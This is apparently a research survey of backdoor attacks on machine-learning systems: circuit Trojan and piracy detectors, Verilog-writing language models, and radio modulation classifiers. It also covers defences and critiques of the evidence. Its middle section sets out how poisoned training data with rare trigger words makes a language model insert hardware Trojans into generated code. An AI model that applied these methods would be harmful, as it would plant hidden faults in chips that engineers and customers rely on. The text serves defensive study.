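*b* ⊕ 1 ⊕ 1 = *b*

The number 01101001 becomes 10010110 after the first inversion and 01101001 again after the second. Every intermediate bit toggles whenever the original bit does, so toggle coverage is 100%. The chain contains no conditions, so the simulation also executes every line.

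To insert the trigger, the attacker finds the wires that directly feed the circuit's outputs, chooses one with full coverage, and places the chain between that wire and the output. Removing the chain from the graph would cut the output off from the rest of the circuit, so software that trims disconnected parts leaves the chain in place. The attacker can adjust the trigger's size by adding inversions or by writing a separate line of code for each bit. One 8-bit adder received 12 inversions. A final check confirms that the original and altered circuits are equivalent.

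### An attacker who controls the labels

In *PoisonedGNN*, the attacker is an outside company that trains the network for a customer. Unlike the malicious layout designer, who could only contribute data labeled by simulation, this company can change the labels. It adds the trigger to some infected circuits and relabels them "Trojan-free", and also adds the trigger to some circuits that really are Trojan-free.

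The trainer also needs an accomplice. For the Trojan detector, this is a supplier who puts both a Trojan and the trigger into a circuit block. For the piracy detector, it is a thief who adds the trigger to a stolen design.

### Results by trigger size and poisoning rate

The piracy test used 74 netlists, all of them disguised versions of three small circuits, which gave 2,701 pairs. Without poisoning, the network classified every test pair correctly. The following success rates are averages over poisoning rates from 10% to 60% of the training graphs:

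| Trigger size (share of the circuit's nodes) | Average attack success rate | Estimate for copied pairs only |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 75.2% | 25% |
| 5% | 83.8% | 51% |
| 20% | 92.7% | 78% |

The last column gives estimates because the published averages appear to include pairs of different designs, for which "no piracy" is already the right answer. Such pairs make up 67% of the dataset, so an attack that did nothing would still score about 67%. The 2% trigger at a poisoning rate of 10% scored 67.4%, so it may not have worked at all. The estimates assume that the test pairs had the same mix and that every pair of different designs counted as a success. Stronger settings clearly worked. With trigger size and poisoning rate both at 20%, the attack succeeded every time, and accuracy on clean pairs stayed at 100%.

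For Trojan detection, Alrahis and colleagues used three circuits: AES (encryption), PIC (a small processor) and RS232 (a serial port). They poisoned 15%, 20% or 25% of the training circuits. These are averages over all three circuits and poisoning rates:

| Trigger size | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy of the backdoored detector |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 83.1% | 56.7% |
| 30% | 100% | 64.7% |
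| 40% | 100% | 69.2% |
| 50% | 100% | 78.1% |

(The success rates for 40% and 50% follow from the other published averages.)

At a poisoning rate of 25%, the attack succeeded every time on AES and PIC, even with the smallest trigger. On RS232 it needed a larger trigger, probably because the circuit is small. A 20% trigger has about 2,800 nodes in AES but 134 in RS232. At a poisoning rate of 15%, judging from the averages, the smallest trigger succeeded only about 60% of the time.

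Clean accuracy is a bigger problem for the attacker. The unpoisoned detectors averaged 82.5%, so a customer who tested the network would probably reject one that scored 56.7%. Only the 50% trigger came close to the original accuracy, which in AES means adding about 7,000 nodes.

Kazemi Abharian and Pudukotai Dinakarrao (2026), in *GRAFT*, object that a long chain of XOR operations looks unnatural. They instead use multiplexers, switches that pass on one of two inputs. Ordinary designs contain many multiplexers, and one whose inputs both carry the same signal has no effect. On the same three circuits, their attack succeeded 98% to 100% of the time, even with only 5% of the training circuits poisoned. In datasets this small, 5% is about one circuit, which is very little to learn from, so testing an unpoisoned detector on the same altered circuits would help show how much the backdoor contributed.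 The claim that multiplexers are harder to notice than XOR chains is plausible, but the paper argues for it without testing it.

### A second network inside the detector

A trainer who controls the whole model doesn't have to teach one network both to detect malicious circuits and to overlook the attacker's. *Design of AI Trojans for Evading Machine Learning-based Detection of Hardware Trojans* (Pan and Mishra, 2022) attacks a detector that works on a list of measurements instead of a graph. The detector uses eight measurements for each suspicious region of a netlist, mostly from the region's input side, such as the number of nearby flip-flops (one-bit memory cells) and the distance to the circuit's inputs.

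1. Train the detector normally on these features.
2. Choose three other features, all on the output side: the number of flip-flops, the number of loops and the distance to the circuit's outputs. Changing these need not affect the first eight.
3. Rewrite parts of some circuits in ways that preserve their function, changing fewer than 25 gates.
4. Train a second network, called the payload model, to tell the rewritten circuits from the originals by the three output-side features.
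5. Combine the networks so that the payload model reverses the detector's answer when it recognises a rewritten circuit and otherwise adds nothing. Merge their nodes to hide the second network.

The experiments used 50 netlists from Trust-Hub, a public collection of circuits for research on hardware Trojans. The normal detector was 98.5% accurate. With a three-layer payload model, the attack reached a 100% success rate after about five rewrites, but the rate then fluctuated by about 10% as rewrites increased. A 22-layer model needed about 20 rewrites, but its success rate was more stable. An earlier attack with adversarial examples needed 44 rewrites and was less successful.

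These triggers are much smaller than the XOR chains, but the combined model requires eleven features, so the attacker must also influence which measurements the customer's software extracts. A customer who knew that the detector should need only eight features might become suspicious.

Alrahis and Sinanoglu (2023), in *Graph Neural Networks for Hardware Vulnerability Analysis*, combined the two approaches. They trained a second graph network to recognise XOR chains and calculated the final answer as

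*z* = *y*(1 − *x*)

where *y* is 1 if the normal detector finds a Trojan and *x* is 1 if the second network finds the trigger. With a 50% trigger, the attack succeeded every time on all three circuits, and clean accuracy was the same as the normal detector's. With a 20% trigger, it succeeded 80% to 87.5% of the time, and clean accuracy fell from 80% to 60% on AES and from 87.5% to 75% on RS232.

### What a customer can do

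Retraining on clean circuits sometimes removes the backdoor. When Alrahis and colleagues retrained their detectors for 200 epochs, the attack success rate fell from 100% to 0% on AES and PIC but stayed at 100% on RS232. Retraining for 50 epochs had no effect on any of the three. The original training also took 200 epochs, so a customer able to retrain for that long would have little need for an outside trainer.

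The payload model is harder to remove. In a later journal article, *AI Trojan Attack for Evading Machine Learning-based Detection of Hardware Trojans*, Pan and Mishra let the customer retrain for 200 epochs on other circuits, and the attack still succeeded 66% to 82% of the time. When the customer also trained on randomly rewritten circuits, the rate was 61% to 76%. They argue that retraining mainly changes the part of the model that finds Trojans and leaves the payload model almost untouched.

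They also tested several defences from image research. Pruning cut the attack's average success rate to 24% if the two networks were still separate, but only to 98% if the attacker had merged their nodes. STRIP failed because clean and rewritten circuits produced similar entropies. Neural Cleanse normally searches for a patch of pixels, so they adapted it to rewrite the circuit at random and check whether any rewrite changed the detector's answer. This version recognised backdoored models with 83% to 98% accuracy, but its running time rose from 18 seconds on the smallest model to more than four and a half hours on the largest.

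Randomised smoothing failed completely as a defence in *PoisonedGNN*. The defender classifies 20 random pieces of the circuit's graph and takes a majority vote, hoping that most pieces will not contain the trigger. But most pieces did not contain the Trojan either, so the detectors labelled every circuit "Trojan-free".

Optimising the circuit before inspection is more promising. Standard design software deletes inversions that cancel each other out, and Alrahis and colleagues found that circuits with and without the trigger produced identical netlists once optimised. The same software would presumably delete a multiplexer with two identical inputs.

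However, optimisation can also delete evidence. When Yasaei and colleagues translated their infected designs into netlists, they had to set the software to keep all signals the designer had defined, because it would otherwise have removed Trojans that don't affect any output. That setting might also preserve the trigger. The customer would also need a detector for netlists, and Yasaei and colleagues' netlist detector was less sensitive than their RTL one.

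Alrahis and colleagues also expect that detectors that classify each gate by its immediate surroundings will resist their attack, because a trigger near the output may be too far from the Trojan to affect how its gates are classified. They did not test this, and they suggest that an attacker could respond with a payload model.

### How much the small benchmarks support

The AES and PIC test sets contained only five circuits each, and the RS232 set contained eight. With randomised smoothing, the detectors called every circuit "Trojan-free" and were right 20% of the time on AES and PIC and 12.5% on RS232, so each set had exactly one Trojan-free circuit. A detector that flagged every circuit would therefore score 80% on AES and PIC and 87.5% on RS232, which is what the unpoisoned detectors scored. Those detectors may have made different mistakes that gave the same scores, but these tests do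 not show that they could tell infected circuits from clean ones.

Four infected AES circuits are also too few to estimate the success rate precisely. An attack that worked only 47% of the time would still succeed on all four about one time in 20. The evidence is weaker still because the circuits are variants of one design. The piracy test has more pairs, but they all come from the same 74 netlists, so most test circuits had probably appeared in training as part of other pairs. Success across several circuits and settings makes it credible that a trainer can plant such a backdoor, but it doesn't show how often the backdoor would work on an unfamiliar design.

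Other research on hardware Trojans has the same weakness. Krieg (2023), in *Reflections on Trusting TrustHUB*, calls Trust-Hub the de facto standard, and *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2024) notes that the accuracy of most machine-learning detectors depends on it. Popryho, Pal and Partin-Vaisband (2025), in *Automated Hardware Trojan Insertion in Industrial-Scale Designs*, report that Trust-Hub's circuits have at most tens of thousands of gates, while commercial designs routinely have tens or hundreds of millions of cells. When they built larger test circuits, with up to 9.7 million connections, leading graph-based detectors failed to find the Trojans. On designs of that size, a dishonest supplier might not need a backdoor to get a Trojan past such a detector.

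## What happens when a backdoored language model writes the circuit?

The chip-design tools described so far check existing designs, but language models can write new ones. An engineer types a request, such as "design an 8-bit counter with a synchronous reset", and the model generates Verilog code. If the model has a backdoor, the attacker doesn't need an accomplice at a supplier, because the model inserts the hardware Trojan into the code the engineer requested.

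Developers usually make a model that writes circuit code by fine-tuning a general language model on pairs of a request *x* and matching code *y*. As with a transcription model, an attacker can poison the data by adding pairs (*A*(*x*), *g*(*y*)), where *A* now puts a trigger into the request and *g* makes a malicious change to the code.

A backdoored hotspot detector outputs a target label, whereas a backdoored Verilog-writing model changes a few lines in a longer text, and the change can be different for every kind of circuit. This makes the attack success rate harder to measure, because somebody has to decide whether each design contains the change. The attack may also have two triggers: a word in the request that makes the model write the faulty logic, and a rare input that sets off the fault in the finished chip.

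### Why the training data is easy to poison

Chip companies rarely publish their code. In April 2025, GitHub had 132,264 popular repositories written mainly in Python but only 848 in Verilog or its successor SystemVerilog, according to *hdl2v* (2025). *ML For Hardware Design Interpretability* (2025) attributes the shortage to competition within the industry and the small number of chip designers.

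Developers have to train these models on whatever code they can find or generate. VeriGen, an early Verilog-writing model, was trained on files from GitHub and textbooks. RTLCoder, another model, was trained on about 27,000 pairs of requests and code written by GPT-3.5. Most such datasets are checked for little beyond correct syntax. When Rajabi, Yang and Patnaik (2026), in *VeriLadder*, ran the RTLCoder designs through synthesis software, 28% could not be turned into circuits. They then asked a second language model to rebuild working designs from the original requests alone, and only 26.1% of its circuits were equivalent to the originals. These errors are accidental, but checks that miss so many of them would probably miss a malicious sample too.

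General-purpose models now write much better Verilog than small specialised ones. Wang, Stoffelen and colleagues (2026), in *ChipArc*, built an agent on Kimi K3 that solved 89 of 92 tasks from CVDP, a benchmark written by engineers. *Agentic Hardware Design as Repository-Level Code Evolution* (2026) reports 100% on several CVDP categories for an agent based on GPT-5.3. The specialised 32-billion-parameter model in *RTL-Interact* (2026) solved 48.7% of CVDP tasks at the first attempt, though the agents could test and repair their code. Rezakhani, Azar and Kamali (2026), in *RTLGuard*, argue that companies may still prefer to run a small model on their own computers to avoid sending confidential designs to a cloud service. Such a company may download a model that an unknown party has fine-tuned.

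### Five places for a trigger

Mankali, Bhandari and colleagues (2024), in *RTL-Breaker*, present what they describe as the first backdoor attack on Verilog-writing models. Their attacker can alter the training data, for example through a GitHub repository, but has no control over the training. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, on VeriGen's code:

1. Count the words in the training data and choose a rare one that an engineer might plausibly use, such as "robust" or "secure". A common word would activate the backdoor too often.
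2. Write a malicious version of one type of circuit. It must have correct syntax and look like ordinary Verilog.
3. Use GPT-3.5 to produce varied versions of both clean and malicious samples, so that the trigger is the consistent difference between them.
4. Mix 4 or 5 poisoned samples with 95 clean ones for that type of circuit, and fine-tune the model.

They tried triggers in five places:

| Place | Trigger | Circuit | Effect |
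|---|---|---|---|
| Request | "arithmetic" | Adder | Correct sums, but a slower circuit |
| Comment | "simple" and "secure" | Priority encoder, which picks the most important active input | Wrong output for one input pattern |
| Module name | "robust" | Arbiter, which shares a resource between users | Unfair choice for one pattern of requests |
| Signal name | An unusual name for the write signal | Queue | Loses one particular data value |
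| Code structure | Logic that reacts to the falling edge of the clock | Memory | Wrong data at one address |

The slower adder is the least conspicuous because it still adds correctly. The clean model wrote a carry look-ahead adder, which uses extra logic to calculate the carries in parallel. The backdoored model wrote a ripple-carry adder, in which each bit has to wait for the carry from the bit before it, so the delay grows with the length of the numbers.

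The five places for a trigger differ less in use than they seem to. With the comment trigger, for example, the engineer's request must still contain the keywords from the poisoned comment. The attacker therefore depends on engineers using those keywords, but never needs to contact them. A keyword like "secure" also targets the customers who care most about security.

Mankali and colleagues say that the backdoored model reliably produced the malicious logic, but they give no attack success rate. In *Semantic Consensus Decoding*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) later reported a rate for a similar trigger, the word "security" in the request. Their backdoor added a hidden register that copies an input. The register doesn't affect the circuit's outputs, but it might leak information through side effects such as power use. When they poisoned 5% of about 12,000 training pairs, the attack succeeded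 82% to 98% of the time across three models with roughly 7 billion parameters each.

They also varied the poisoning rate on one of the models, Qwen2.5-Coder, and averaged the results over three triggers: "security", a meaningless word and a harmless-looking sentence. The attack succeeded 45.5% of the time when 1% of the pairs (about 120) were poisoned, and 97.0% of the time when 10% were. Larger versions of Qwen were easier to backdoor. At a 5% poisoning rate, the average success rate rose from 78.6% with 0.5 billion parameters to 94.2% with 14 billion. Liu and colleagues similarly suggested that hotspot detectors with more capacity are more vulnerable. Nobody in these studies attacked a model as capable as Kimi K3 or GPT-5.3.

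### Why a good test score means little

The usual measure of a Verilog-writing model is pass@k, the probability that at least one of *k* attempts passes a task's tests. If the model writes *n* designs for a task and *c* of them pass, the estimate is

pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

averaged over all tasks. C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* designs from *n*, so the fraction is the chance of choosing only failures. With *n* = 10 and *c* = 4, pass@1 is 40% and pass@5 is 1 − 6/252, or 97.6%. Real models gain less from extra attempts, because they fail some tasks nearly every time. In *LLM4RTL* (2026), Qwen2.5-Coder-7B had a pass@1 of 36.3% and a pass@5 of 48.4% on VerilogEval, a benchmark of 156 tasks.

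Mankali and colleagues measured pass@1 on VerilogEval with *n* = 10. The model with the arbiter backdoor scored 0.97 times as high as the clean model, and the model with the queue backdoor scored 0.95 times as high. They conclude that VerilogEval could not detect the malicious changes. They also note that its requests rarely contain the kind of unusual word that serves as a trigger. The benchmark therefore had little chance to expose the backdoors, and in effect it compared the models' clean accuracy.

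Yang and colleagues ran a more demanding test by inserting the trigger into every VerilogEval request. With the "security" trigger, 93.6% of the poisoned Qwen model's designs contained the hidden register, yet its pass@1 was 46.2%, compared with 41.7% for a model trained on clean data and given the ordinary requests. VerilogEval's tests check only a circuit's outputs, which the register doesn't change.

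A fault that does change the outputs can escape too. The program that tests a circuit, called a test bench, feeds it a list of inputs and compares the results with the expected ones. If the fault appears for only one value of a *b*-bit input, *T* random inputs all miss it with probability

(1 − 2<sup>−*b*</sup>)<sup>*T*</sup>

With an 8-bit input, 100 random tests miss the fault 68% of the time, and with a 32-bit input, a million random tests miss it 99.98% of the time. The faults in the arbiter, the queue and the memory depend on only four or eight bits, so an engineer could find them by trying all 16 or 256 values. A more careful attacker would use a wider input or a sequence of several inputs.

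Test benches also miss errors that nobody planted. Wang and colleagues found that 31 of 448 model-written designs that had passed the official CVDP tests were functionally wrong. They had reference designs for only 216 of the 448, so the true number may be higher. Formal equivalence checking can compare a circuit with a trusted reference over all possible inputs. It would catch the faulty memory but accept the slow adder, which gives the same outputs as the fast one. Timing analysis would be more likely to reveal that change.

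VerilogEval scores have another weakness as evidence of quality. *LLMs for Secure Hardware Design and Related Problems* (Knechtel, Sinanoglu and Karri, 2026) reports that most commercial models show signs of having seen nearly all of the benchmark during training.

### Cleaning the data and rewording requests

Removing all comments from the training code would get rid of triggers hidden there, but not the other four kinds of trigger. When Mankali and colleagues did this, pass@1 fell by a factor of 1.62, which would take a model from 40% to about 25%. Comments explain in ordinary language what the code does, so a model learning to turn requests into code loses useful information without them.

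Rezakhani, Mashnoor and colleagues (2026), in *SafeTune*, filter the data more selectively. They convert each design into a data flow graph and use a graph neural network to look for hardware Trojans, as in the circuit detectors already described. A second model scores several rewordings of each request for suspicious language, and they keep the one with the lowest score. Once the Verilog-writing model is in use, another language model rewords every request before it arrives. The attack success rates were:

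| Defence | Qwen2.5-Coder, 14 billion parameters | CodeLlama, 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94% | 96% |
| Cleaning the training data | 91% | 94% |
| Rewording requests during use | 37% | 40% |
| Both | 33% | 37% |

Filtering the data barely helped, even though the filter had probably trained on close relatives of the Trojans it had to find. The researchers had used a language model to expand 70 known Trojans into 2,500 samples. The benefit of adding filtering to rewording is also uncertain. The results for the five circuit types imply that the attack succeeded about 41% of the time on Qwen with rewording alone, not 37%, and on one type it succeeded more often with both defences than with rewording alone.

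The filter needs labelled examples of clean and malicious designs, even though Rezakhani and colleagues assume that the defender has no trusted clean dataset. Rewording requests doesn't require such examples, but it can preserve a trigger's meaning. When Yang and colleagues had GPT-5 reword requests that contained "security", the attack still succeeded 46% to 51% of the time on VerilogEval. They note that a synonym such as "secure" may also activate the backdoor.

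### Comparing two versions of the request

Semantic Consensus Decoding works while the model is writing. Yang and colleagues assume that an attacker will hide the trigger in words that don't affect what the circuit does, because a change to the circuit's function might fail a test. The method has three steps:

1. A small language model reduces the request to its functional requirements. "Provide a security 8-bit synchronous counter, the code should be clean" becomes "8-bit synchronous counter".
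2. Before each new token (a word or part of a word), the Verilog-writing model scores every possible token twice, once from the full request and once from the reduced one.
3. The software combines the two lists of scores and chooses the next token from the result.

If ℓ<sub>full</sub> and ℓ<sub>key</sub> are the two lists, the combination is

ℓ = ℓ<sub>key</sub> + e<sup>−β*D*</sup> (ℓ<sub>full</sub> − ℓ<sub>key</sub>)

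where *D* is the root-mean-square difference between them and β is normally 1.5. When the lists agree, *D* is close to 0 and the full request decides. When *D* is 2, only e<sup>−3</sup>, or 5%, of the difference remains. This lets harmless remarks about style influence the code while suppressing words that change the scores drastically.

The attack success rate on VerilogEval, averaged over three models and three triggers, fell from 89% to 2.2%. On a second benchmark, ResBench, it fell from 93% to 1.4% in the main results, although a later table for the same setting implies 2.6%. Average pass@1 was at least as high as for models trained on clean data. The defender doesn't need trusted Verilog code or access to the weights, but must be able to read and change the token scores, which many commercial services don't allow. The small model also needs training on annotated requests. Two engineers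 annotated the first 100, and GPT-4o annotated the rest.

Yang and colleagues also derive a limit on how much a trigger can achieve. If it shifts the scores by Δ and *D* is about equal to Δ, the shift that remains is Δe<sup>−βΔ</sup>, which is never more than 1/(βe), or 0.25 for β = 1.5. But *D* is an average over the whole vocabulary, so it can differ from Δ. If a trigger raises the score of one token by 10 and leaves 99,999 others unchanged, *D* is only 0.03, and about 9.5 of the 10 points remain. The low success rates suggest that the backdoors in the experiments changed many scores. An attacker might be able to train a more selective backdoor, though this could be hard with poisoned data alone.

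The assumption about where triggers go also has exceptions. In *RTL-Breaker*, one trigger is the name of a signal and another is the use of the falling clock edge. Both are functional requirements, so the small model should keep them. Yang and colleagues tested only the "security" trigger from that work. They discuss triggers disguised as functional requirements but did not test any. As an extreme safeguard, they tried ignoring the request and using only the circuit's name and its list of inputs and outputs. The attack then never succeeded, but pass@1 fell from 45.9% to 17.1%, since different circuits, such as an adder and a multiplier, can have the same inputs and outputs.

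### Repairing the model

The RTLGuard method retrains a suspect model with the help of a smaller one, called the teacher. The defender needs the suspect model's weights and a set of trusted request–code pairs, but not the poisoned data or the trigger. Rezakhani and colleagues used 5,000 trusted pairs to train the teacher, then adjusted the suspect model by minimising

*L* = *L*<sub>code</sub> + 0.9 *L*<sub>output</sub> + 0.03 *L*<sub>internal</sub>

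The first term rewards the correct code for each trusted request. The second keeps the suspect model's token probabilities close to the teacher's, and the third does the same for their internal representations. The teacher had 7 billion parameters in the first row of the next table and 3 billion in the others:

| Suspect model | Pass@1 before poisoning | Pass@1 after poisoning | Pass@1 after repair | Attack success rate before and after repair |
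|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 7 billion | 32.1% | 19.2% | 45.5% | 91% → 16% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 14 billion | 41.7% | 17.9% | 43.6% | 94% → 18% |
| CodeLlama, 13 billion | 35.9% | 21.2% | 40.4% | 93% → 18% |
| CodeV-R1 | 57.1% | 29.5% | 31.4% | 68% → 16% |

Much of the benefit comes from the trusted data. The first term alone reduced the attack success rate on the smaller Qwen model to 30%. Adding the other two terms reduced it to 16% and clearly improved pass@1. But CodeV-R1, the best model before the attack, recovered very little of its lost ability.

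The attack was also unusually crude. The researchers fine-tuned each model on 8,000 malicious samples and only 2,000 clean ones, and every model lost between 40% and 57% of its original pass@1. A company that tested such a model would probably reject it before trying to repair it. The experiment can't show whether a stealthier backdoor would be easier to remove because it relies on fewer samples, or harder because it interferes less with normal code.

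Another language model judged which designs contained a Trojan. A second judge gave the same success rate in one setting, and manual checks agreed with the labels more than 90% of the time. Most of the remaining cases were changes to a circuit's function, which can resemble ordinary programming errors. Running the judge on designs from a model that was never poisoned would show how many of these cases are false alarms, but Rezakhani and colleagues report no such test. They also did not test an attacker who knew about the method. *SafeTune* does not include a test of this kind of attacker either.

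A defender who has found the poisoned samples can try to make the model forget them. Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *SALAD*, fine-tuned a model on 835 designs with malicious changes from *RTL-Breaker*, then applied several unlearning methods. A common approach is to minimise

*L*<sub>retain</sub> − λ *L*<sub>forget</sub>

which keeps the model's errors low on ordinary code and raises them on the poisoned designs. They measured how much of each poisoned design the model still reproduced. The overlap was 94% before unlearning, and the most aggressive methods cut it to 3%. However, a model that had never seen the poisoned designs already scored 74%, because most of each design is ordinary code. An overlap of 3% therefore means that the model has lost the ordinary code along with the malicious lines. The method that Wang and colleagues selected left the overlap at 72%, close to the clean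 model's. They did not measure how often the trigger still produced a malicious design, so the backdoor may or may not have survived.

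## How can a phase shift become a trigger in a radio classifier?

A radio transmitter sends data by varying a carrier wave, an oscillation at a fixed frequency *f*. It can change the wave's amplitude *a* (its strength) and its phase φ (how far along its cycle it is). Any such wave is the sum of two simpler ones:

*a* cos(2π*ft* + φ) = *I* cos(2π*ft*) − *Q* sin(2π*ft*)

where *I* = *a* cos φ is the in-phase component and *Q* = *a* sin φ is the quadrature component. A receiver measures both at regular intervals, and each pair of numbers is an I/Q sample. On a graph with *I* across and *Q* up, a sample's distance from the centre is the wave's amplitude and its angle is the phase. Shifting the phase rotates every sample around the centre by the same angle.

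A digital modulation scheme assigns groups of bits to points on this graph. Each transmitted point is a symbol, and the full set of points is the scheme's constellation:

| Scheme | Constellation | Bits per symbol | Smallest rotation that leaves it unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| BPSK | Two opposite points | 1 | 180° |
| QPSK | Four points on a circle | 2 | 90° |
| 8PSK | Eight points on a circle | 3 | 45° |
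| QAM16 | A four-by-four grid | 4 | 90° |

Noise scatters the received samples around these points. Engineers measure the noise by the signal-to-noise ratio in decibels, 10 log<sub>10</sub>(signal power / noise power). At 10 dB the signal has ten times the noise's power, at 0 dB the two have equal power, and at −20 dB the noise has 100 times the signal's power.

### Recognising the modulation

Modulation classification means working out from a received signal which modulation scheme the transmitter used. Engineers traditionally did this by calculating statistics that differ between schemes. O'Shea, Corgan and Clancy (2016), in *Convolutional Radio Modulation Recognition Networks*, instead gave a convolutional network the raw I/Q samples as a 2×128 array. They simulated signals from eight digital and three analog schemes. Each example contains only 8 to 16 symbols, so some confusion is unavoidable.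 For instance, a short run of 8PSK symbols may use only points that QPSK also has.

A later version of their dataset contains 220,000 signals, with 1,000 for each scheme at each of 20 noise levels from −20 to 18 dB. It was still a standard benchmark when *HFEMCNet* (2026) used it to test a new classifier, so a poisoned copy could reach many developers.

O'Shea and West (2016), in *Radio Machine Learning Dataset Generation with GNU Radio*, list enforcing spectrum rules among the uses of modulation classification. A regulator could use it to find out who is transmitting in a band, and an unlicensed user might want to pass as somebody else. Davaslioglu and Sagduyu imagine an authentication system that accepts only one type of signal. An attacker could satisfy such a system by transmitting in the permitted scheme, so a backdoor is useful mainly to someone who needs a different one, for example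 to send four bits per symbol instead of three. A wrong classification can also disrupt a receiver that uses the result to decode the signal.

### Rotating the training signals

The attacker in Davaslioglu and Sagduyu's experiment can change the training data but doesn't know the network. The main test had two classes, QAM16 and 8PSK, with 8PSK as the target label:

1. Pick some QAM16 training signals at random and choose an angle θ.
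2. Rotate every I/Q sample in those signals by θ.
3. Change their labels to "8PSK" and let the victim train on the data.
4. Transmit a QAM16 signal with the same rotation.

The rotation matrix, with a semicolon between its rows, is

*G*<sub>θ</sub> = [cos θ, sin θ; −sin θ, cos θ]

so *I*′ = *I* cos θ + *Q* sin θ and *Q*′ = −*I* sin θ + *Q* cos θ. Take the QAM16 point (3, 1) and θ = 30°. Then *I*′ = 3 × 0.866 + 1 × 0.5 = 3.10, and *Q*′ = −3 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.866 = −0.63. The point has moved 30° clockwise, from 18.4° above the horizontal axis to 11.6° below it. Its distance from the centre is still √10, or 3.16, so the signal is no stronger or weaker than before.

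The receiver gets

*y* = *Hx*′ + *n*

where *H* is the effect of the channel (the path between transmitter and receiver), *n* is noise, and *x*′ is *G*<sub>θ</sub>*x* with the trigger or *x* without it. Rotating a signal before it passes through the channel has the same effect as rotating it afterwards, so *HG*<sub>θ</sub>*x* = *G*<sub>θ</sub>*Hx*. The attacker can therefore prepare the poisoned samples by rotating recorded signals, without knowing *H*.

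Davaslioglu and Sagduyu used 80% of the data for training and averaged the results over 50 repetitions. With 100 poisoned signals, the attack success rate was above 90% at every noise level. With 400, accuracy on clean signals stayed very close to that of an unpoisoned classifier. They say a small rotation is enough, but don't specify the angle in their description of this test.

The success rates at the worst noise levels are weaker evidence of a working backdoor than they appear. At −20 dB, the noise hides most of the difference between a rotated signal and an ordinary one. A classifier that labeled nearly every signal 8PSK would have a success rate above 90%, and its clean accuracy would be about 50%, no worse than that of a classifier without a backdoor that was guessing. The success rate at these levels therefore needs to be compared with the share of ordinary QAM16 signals that the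 same classifier labels 8PSK.

Salmi and Bogucka (2026), in *Physical Backdoor Attack Against Deep Learning-based Modulation Classification*, repeated the rotation attack to compare it with their own, which uses distortion from the transmitter's amplifier. Their simulation used 11 classes of signals that spread data over many narrow carriers. At 8 dB, the rotation attack had to poison 12% of all training symbols to succeed 95% of the time. With 5% poisoned, it succeeded less than 80% of the time when the noise was strong.

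### Are 100 poisoned signals few?

Davaslioglu and Sagduyu write that the attack needs only a few poisoned samples, and they count 100 as 10% of the data. That percentage is based on all 1,000 QAM16 signals at one noise level, but only 800 of those are in the training set. The 100 poisoned signals are therefore 12.5% of the QAM16 training signals, or about 6% of the training signals in both classes combined. Elsewhere in the paper, they count 48 poisoned signals as 6%, which implies a denominator of 800.

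If one classifier trains on all 20 noise levels, 100 signals per level add up to 2,000. The test of clean accuracy used 400 poisoned signals, equal to half of the QAM16 training signals at a given noise level, whereas some attacks on speech recognition needed to alter less than 1% of the training clips. The rotation attack takes little effort because a short program can rotate thousands of recordings, but the attacker must control a substantial part of the data.

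### When the channel rotates the signal too

A real channel also shifts the phase. At 2.4 GHz, a frequency that Wi-Fi uses, the wavelength is 12.5 centimetres, so moving the receiver about 3 centimetres further away rotates the constellation by 90°. The clocks in the transmitter and receiver also differ slightly. If their frequencies are 1 kHz apart, the constellation turns another 46° during a 128-microsecond signal. O'Shea and West list random phase errors among the effects present in virtually every real radio system.

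Suppose the channel adds a phase φ that is equally likely to have any value. With the trigger, the total rotation θ + φ is also equally likely to have any value, so signals with and without the trigger have exactly the same statistics, and no classifier can learn to treat them differently. The attack would succeed no more often than the classifier mistakes ordinary QAM16 signals for 8PSK.

The high success rate at moderate noise levels therefore suggests that phases in the dataset vary much less than this. O'Shea and colleagues say that their examples have random rotations. However, the software that generated the dataset has no separate step for a constant phase offset between transmitter and receiver, and the frequency errors it simulates are negligible. The attack probably relies on this simplification. Salmi and Bogucka's model of the received signal includes a phase offset, but they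 don't give its range, so their repetition of the attack doesn't show whether it would work with widely varying phases.

Rotating QAM16 by 90° gives the same constellation, so a 90° phase shift would have almost no effect as a trigger. A 45° shift is the most distinctive because it is halfway between two rotations that look the same.

Some classifiers correct a signal's phase before classifying it. *An Efficient Deep Learning Model for Automatic Modulation Recognition* (2021) presents a network that estimates each signal's phase offset and compensates for it, mainly to improve accuracy. This correction might also remove the trigger, because the trigger resembles an ordinary phase offset. But a network that learns the correction from poisoned data could also learn to preserve the trigger.

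### Random rotations as a defence

Davaslioglu and Sagduyu tried to disrupt the trigger by randomly rotating the training signals. At 10 dB, clean accuracy fell from 80% to 52%. When they also rotated each signal before classification, it fell to 37%. They conclude that the defence is ineffective because it reduces accuracy on clean signals too much.

These results are surprisingly poor. If they come from the two-class test, 37% is worse than guessing. Rotation also leaves the amplitudes unchanged, and amplitude alone is enough to distinguish the two schemes, because 8PSK symbols all have the same amplitude and QAM16 symbols have three different ones. Part of the loss may come from the false labels. After a random rotation, a poisoned QAM16 signal looks like any other QAM16 signal, so the network is trained on the same kind of input with contradictory labels.

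Other researchers have had better results with rotation. Huang, Pan and colleagues (2019), in *Data Augmentation for Deep Learning-based Radio Modulation Classification*, added copies of every training signal rotated by 90°, 180° and 270°, and combined the network's predictions for all four versions of each test signal, including the unrotated one. On the same 11-scheme dataset, accuracy rose by about 8% at signal-to-noise ratios from −6 to −2 dB and by about 2% from 4 dB upwards. But quarter turns would be a poor defence against this attack because they leave the QAM16 constellation unchanged, so a signal the attacker has rotated by 20° would still be 20° away from its normal position.

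A defence needs to use many different rotation angles. *LinksIQ* (2020) trained classifiers on a mix of rotations between 0° and 90° at 10 dB, and those that used suitable statistics remained accurate when the receiver captured the transmitter's whole bandwidth. *Building The Ph(ysical)AI Layer Of Machine Intelligence* (2026) routinely trains signal models with random rotations over the full circle. By the argument about random channels, these rotations should also prevent a network from learning a fixed phase shift as a trigger. Davaslioglu and Sagduyu report only clean accuracy for this defence, which doesn't measure whether the trigger still worked.

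### Looking for poisoned signals

Davaslioglu and Sagduyu also looked for the poisoned signals in the activity of the network's last hidden layer. Their first method looks for outliers, using the anomaly score from Neural Cleanse. For an activity value *X*, the score is

|*X* − median| / (1.4826 · MAD)

where MAD is the median absolute deviation, the typical distance from the median. With 480 poisoned signals, the clean and poisoned groups looked different. With 48, the difference was not statistically significant, so an attacker could avoid detection by poisoning less data.

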